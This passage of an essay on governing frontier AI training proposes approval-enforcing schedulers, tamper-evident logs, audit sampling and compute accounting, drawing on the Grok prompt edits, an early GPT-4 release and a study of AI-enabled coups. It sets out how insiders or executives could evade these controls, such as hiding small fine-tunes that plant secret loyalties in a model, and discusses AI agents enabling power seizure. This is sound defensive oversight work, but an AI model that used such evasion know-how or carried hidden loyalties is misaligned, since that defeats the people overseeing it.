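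The test seems to have done little harm. According to NeuronFeed, former OpenAI employee Rosie Campbell testified that the model posed minimal risk, but that OpenAI needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful". Campbell has a point, because a company that excuses a harmless breach will find it harder to object to the next one. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* (2026) lists the test among the red flags that led OpenAI's directors to briefly dismiss Altman in 2023.

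OpenAI could advise against the test but apparently had no technical means of stopping it. A developer's own software can't block a release on a partner's computers. If a partner holds the weights, the contract should require the partner's release system to check for the joint board's approval and to send the developer a record of every use. The developer could instead keep the weights and run the model for the partner on its own machines. That is safer, but a partner that supplies most of the developer's money and computing power may well refuse.

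Outsiders could not have discovered the breach from the companies' descriptions of their process. Microsoft later wrote that it had used the joint review for several frontier models, including GPT-4. That can be true even though GPT-4 reached users in India before the review. A developer that wants to be believed should publish the date each model was approved and the date anyone outside the research team first used it.

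### Swedbank and Grok

In April 2022, staff at Swedbank, one of Sweden's largest banks, changed a central IT system without following the bank's change process. Almost a million customers then saw wrong balances, and some could not make payments. Finansinspektionen, the Swedish financial regulator, fined the bank 850 million kronor in 2023. It found that none of the bank's controls had detected that staff had not followed the process, and it treated this as a separate failing.

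xAI, Musk's AI company, had a similar problem with its chatbot Grok. Early on 14 May 2025 someone edited the system prompt that Grok used on the social network X. Grok began to bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to questions about other subjects. xAI announced that the edit was unauthorised and that whoever made it had circumvented the company's review of prompt changes. It promised to publish Grok's prompts, monitor its answers around the clock and add checks so that staff could not edit the prompt without review.

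It was the second such incident in three months. In February xAI had blamed an employee for a prompt instructing Grok to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. A review that employees can bypass mainly restrains people who intend to follow the rules. If xAI had made review technically unavoidable after the February edit, the second edit would have been much harder to make.

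Customers noticed the wrong balances at Swedbank, and users noticed Grok's answers because they were absurd. A prompt that made a chatbot slightly kinder to one politician, or slightly more likely to recommend the company's own products, could have gone unnoticed for months. A company therefore has to look for missing approvals rather than rely on strange behaviour to reveal a skipped review.

### A scheduler that requires approval

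The scheduler is the software that assigns jobs to accelerators. A company can set it to refuse any job without a valid approval, which works as follows:

1. The approvers sign the approval with personal security keys. The signed record contains the limits in the run's plan, in a form that software can check.
2. An engineer submits a job and cites the approval.
3. The scheduler checks that the signatures are genuine, that they belong to people entitled to approve this class, and that none of them is the requester.
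4. It compares the job with the limits and subtracts the job's compute from what remains.
5. If everything matches, the job starts. Otherwise the engineer gets a message explaining which limit the job would break.

The release system for models and system prompts can work the same way. That would probably have stopped the Grok edit, unless the employee could also change the release system.

Every machine that can load the weights has to run only jobs that the scheduler has accepted. Otherwise an engineer could avoid review by training a model in a session reserved for testing, on servers the hardware team keeps for repairs, or in another department's cloud account. Encrypting the weights of the most capable models closes many of these gaps, provided the decryption key goes only to accepted jobs, because copies on other machines are then unusable. An administrator who can read a running server's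 memory could still steal the weights, so that kind of access should require two people.

Engineers will also need a way around the scheduler when it breaks. The override should require two people, alert the security team immediately and expire within hours, and each use should get a full review afterwards, like other emergency changes. The company should count how often staff use it. If they need it every week, the scheduler is faulty or its limits are too tight, and people will soon treat the override as the normal route.

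Valid signatures only prove that the approvers signed. The scheduler will start the job even if they didn't read the plan or the plan misdescribes the purpose of the run.

### Logs and audits

A log of jobs and approvals is much less useful if someone who avoided review can edit it. One remedy is to include in each entry a digital fingerprint of the entry before it. If someone alters a record from March, its fingerprint no longer matches the one in the next entry. A person who controls the whole log could recalculate all the later fingerprints, so the company should send the newest one to an outside auditor every day. If anyone then rewrote an older entry, the log would no longer match the fingerprints the auditor holds.

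This method protects only what the log contains, so it can't reveal a job that nobody recorded or correct an entry that was false from the start. The company therefore needs records from several systems that different teams run, such as the scheduler, file storage, network and power meters, so an insider would have to hide a job from all of them.

Auditors can then check a sample of past changes. They should classify each one again from the raw records, without seeing its original class, and compare the two classes. Suppose a company makes 10,000 standard changes a year and audits a random 200. If 1% of the changes were in too low a class, the auditors have about an 87% chance of picking at least one of them. If a dishonest employee disguised a single run as a standard change, the auditors have a 2% chance of picking it.

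A random audit is therefore likely to find sloppy habits but unlikely to catch a lone saboteur. The company can improve its odds by drawing most of the sample from the riskiest changes. Suppose 300 of the 10,000 changes involved the most capable model or came close to a limit. If the auditors check 150 of those and 50 of the others, a disguised run among the 300 has a 50% chance of being audited, for the same amount of work. The auditors should still check some ordinary changes, or insiders will learn which kinds are never audited.

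Auditors should also count the requests that fall just below each limit. If 40 runs a year add between 4% and 5% to a model's compute and only six add between 5% and 6%, which requires the senior panel's approval, teams are probably trimming their requests to avoid the panel. Trimming may be harmless, since a smaller run can be safer. But teams can also avoid the panel by splitting a run, so a cluster of requests just below a limit is a reason to check what those teams ran next.

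### Comparing compute used with compute approved

A job that is missing from the scheduler's log still uses accelerators. The company knows how many accelerators it has, so it can add up the hours they were available, subtract every known use and see how many hours are unaccounted for. The table shows this calculation for a hypothetical cluster of 10,000 accelerators over 30 days.

| Use | Accelerator-hours |
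|---|---|
| Available | 7,200,000 |
| Approved training and tests | 6,300,000 |
| Models that staff use in their work | 500,000 |
| Idle | 320,000 |
| Broken or under repair | 50,000 |
| Unexplained | 30,000 |

To see what someone could have done with the missing hours, convert them into operations. If each accelerator performs 10^15 operations a second:

30,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 10^15 = 1.08 × 10^23 FLOP

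That is the maximum. At 40% of peak speed, as in the earlier examples, the total is 4.3 × 10^22 FLOP, enough for 43 of the weekly help-desk fine-tunes. In the illustrative scheme, a team can add 2 × 10^23 FLOP to a model trained with 4 × 10^25 FLOP before the change stops being standard, so even the maximum is about half the allowance. But the allowance covers only approved types of work, and nobody knows what these hours were used for.

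Most unexplained hours will have an ordinary cause, such as a job that crashed before it wrote its log, two systems that recorded different start times, or a speed test by the hardware team. Someone outside the infrastructure team should trace the hours within a few days, and nobody should be able to use a checkpoint from an unexplained job until that person has finished. Staff who report their own unlogged jobs should face no penalty the first time, so that the company can clear up honest mistakes before it looks for deliberate evasion.

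The missing hours are only 0.4% of this cluster's total, and would be less than 0.1% in a fleet of 50,000 accelerators. Ordinary measurement errors could easily hide them, so the company should make the comparison for each server separately. Thirty thousand hours is about what 42 accelerators, or five servers with eight accelerators each, provide in a month, and it is easy to spot five servers that ran at full speed all month without a recorded job.

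An insider could edit the servers' records to show them as idle, but the power meters would still show how much power they drew. If a busy accelerator draws 700 watts and an idle one 100, each of the five servers would draw almost five kilowatts more than an idle server.

Stolen hours are much harder to detect inside an approved run. The RL extension in the earlier example takes 10,000 accelerators for 23 days, or about 5.5 million accelerator-hours. If an engineer on that team diverted 30,000 of those hours to another job, the run would finish about half a percent late, and nobody would think that odd. Auditors can compare the number of tokens the run processed with the number expected from its compute, but they can't predict a run's efficiency to within half a percent.

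Small jobs are the hardest to detect by monitoring chip use. A fine-tune of 10^21 FLOP, which might be enough to plant a hidden loyalty, takes about 700 accelerator-hours, or less than four days on one server. For jobs of this size, monitoring access to model weights works better. Anyone who fine-tunes the company's best model has to load its weights at the start and save new ones at the end. If the storage system records both events and checks each for a matching approval, a secret fine-tune leaves two entries without one, however little compute it uses.

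### When the insider is in charge

These controls make secret training difficult for an ordinary employee, but they do much less to stop executives who appoint both the approvers and the people who run the controls.

| Control | How an engineer might defeat it | How a chief executive might defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Someone else sets the class | Misdescribe the purpose of the run | Choose who sets it |
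| Scheduler refuses unapproved jobs | Find a machine it doesn't cover | Order an exemption for a confidential project |
| Logs that nobody can alter | Avoid the systems that keep them | Restrict who may read them |
| Audits of a sample | Hope the auditors pick other runs | Put the project outside the audit |
| Compute used against compute approved | Keep the job small | Have a large run approved for a vague purpose |

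An engineer who wants to avoid review has to deceive colleagues, but a chief executive can instruct them to keep the project secret. That instruction can sound responsible, because developers have real reasons to hide sensitive work from thieves and foreign governments.

Still, an executive who needs accomplices risks exposure. Suppose one person in ten would knowingly help to train a model with a hidden loyalty, and the plan needs three of them as approvers. An executive who asked people at random would have to approach 30 on average, and the 27 who refused would know about the plan. In practice the executive would pick friends and tell them as little as possible. Requiring approvers from several departments and keeping them in post for fixed terms make it harder to get three friends as approvers.

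This protection weakens as AI takes over more of the work. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a Forethought study, argues that people who seize power have always needed many others to cooperate, and that advanced AI could remove this need. It describes three dangers: AI systems that are openly loyal to an institution's leaders, AI systems with secret loyalties, and a small group with exclusive access to the most powerful capabilities. An executive with 10,000 obedient AI agents might not need any engineers to help with a secret training run or keep quiet about it.

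The study recommends that developers write rules against helping with a coup into the instructions that govern their models' behaviour. It also recommends that independent teams examine the models, training data and training code for secret loyalties, and that security be strong enough to stop senior executives as well as outsiders. Developers should share information about their models' capabilities and how they use their compute. Several independent parties should have access to the strongest capabilities, so that no small group has exclusive access.

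Much of this fits an approval scheme. For example, security that binds executives means that the chief executive has no administrator's account and can't sign approvals for their own projects. Information about compute could include the monthly comparison of hours used with hours approved. The weakness is that the leaders these measures would restrain have to adopt them. Wider access also makes misuse and theft more likely, so the best compromise is probably supervised access for a handful of outside organisations, which adds witnesses without adding thousands of users.

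### What directors and outsiders can check

The board of directors is the obvious body to oversee a chief executive, because it can dismiss one. To do this for training runs, a board committee needs its own access to the approval records, a technical adviser it hires itself, and a monthly list of exemptions, overrides and unexplained compute. The committee should also have to agree before anyone removes an approver, changes the scheduler's rules or restricts access to the logs, because an executive could otherwise use these changes to disable the controls while still following the rules.

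OpenAI's history shows that this oversight can be fragile. Its directors dismissed Altman in November 2023 for a lack of candour, which Altman attributes to miscommunication and a breakdown in trust. Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) reports that he returned five days later, after employees protested. According to The Mendocino Voice, he testified that one of his conditions for returning had been a new board that "would work with me". Although there are good reasons to want a board that functions, directors who have seen their predecessors lose their seats after a dispute with the chief executive may hesitate to start another.

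In court, Musk's lawyer also asked Altman about being chief executive of both the OpenAI company and the foundation that oversees it, and whether he would fire himself if he stepped out of line. Altman replied, "I have no present intent of doing so". The question was partly for show, because the foundation has other directors who could act. But staff who prepare the foundation's papers may work for the person those papers concern, so the committee has good reason to have its own adviser.

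Outside evaluators with much the same access as staff could check what the directors can't. They would have accounts on the company's systems, and could read approvals and logs without asking for them and talk to engineers in private. Once a quarter, they might choose a week at random, use the raw meter readings to repeat the comparison of compute used with compute approved, and trace every copy of the best model's weights. Evaluators who receive only documents the company selects can't do any of this.

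The company still decides how much these evaluators see. It can exclude a project as too sensitive, delay a critical report or decline to renew the arrangement, and an evaluator who wants to keep access may become cautious. The contract should therefore run for a fixed term of several years, let the evaluator say publicly that the company refused a request, and allow only narrow redactions. Payment should come from a source the executives don't control, such as a fund that several developers pay into.

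A handful of evaluators can't watch thousands of jobs, so they will depend on tips from employees. California's SB 53 protects certain staff who report catastrophic risks and requires large developers to give them an anonymous channel. An engineer ordered to exempt a project from the scheduler should be able to send that order to the board committee and the evaluators at the same time. The engineer has little reason to complain if only the chief executive hears the complaint.
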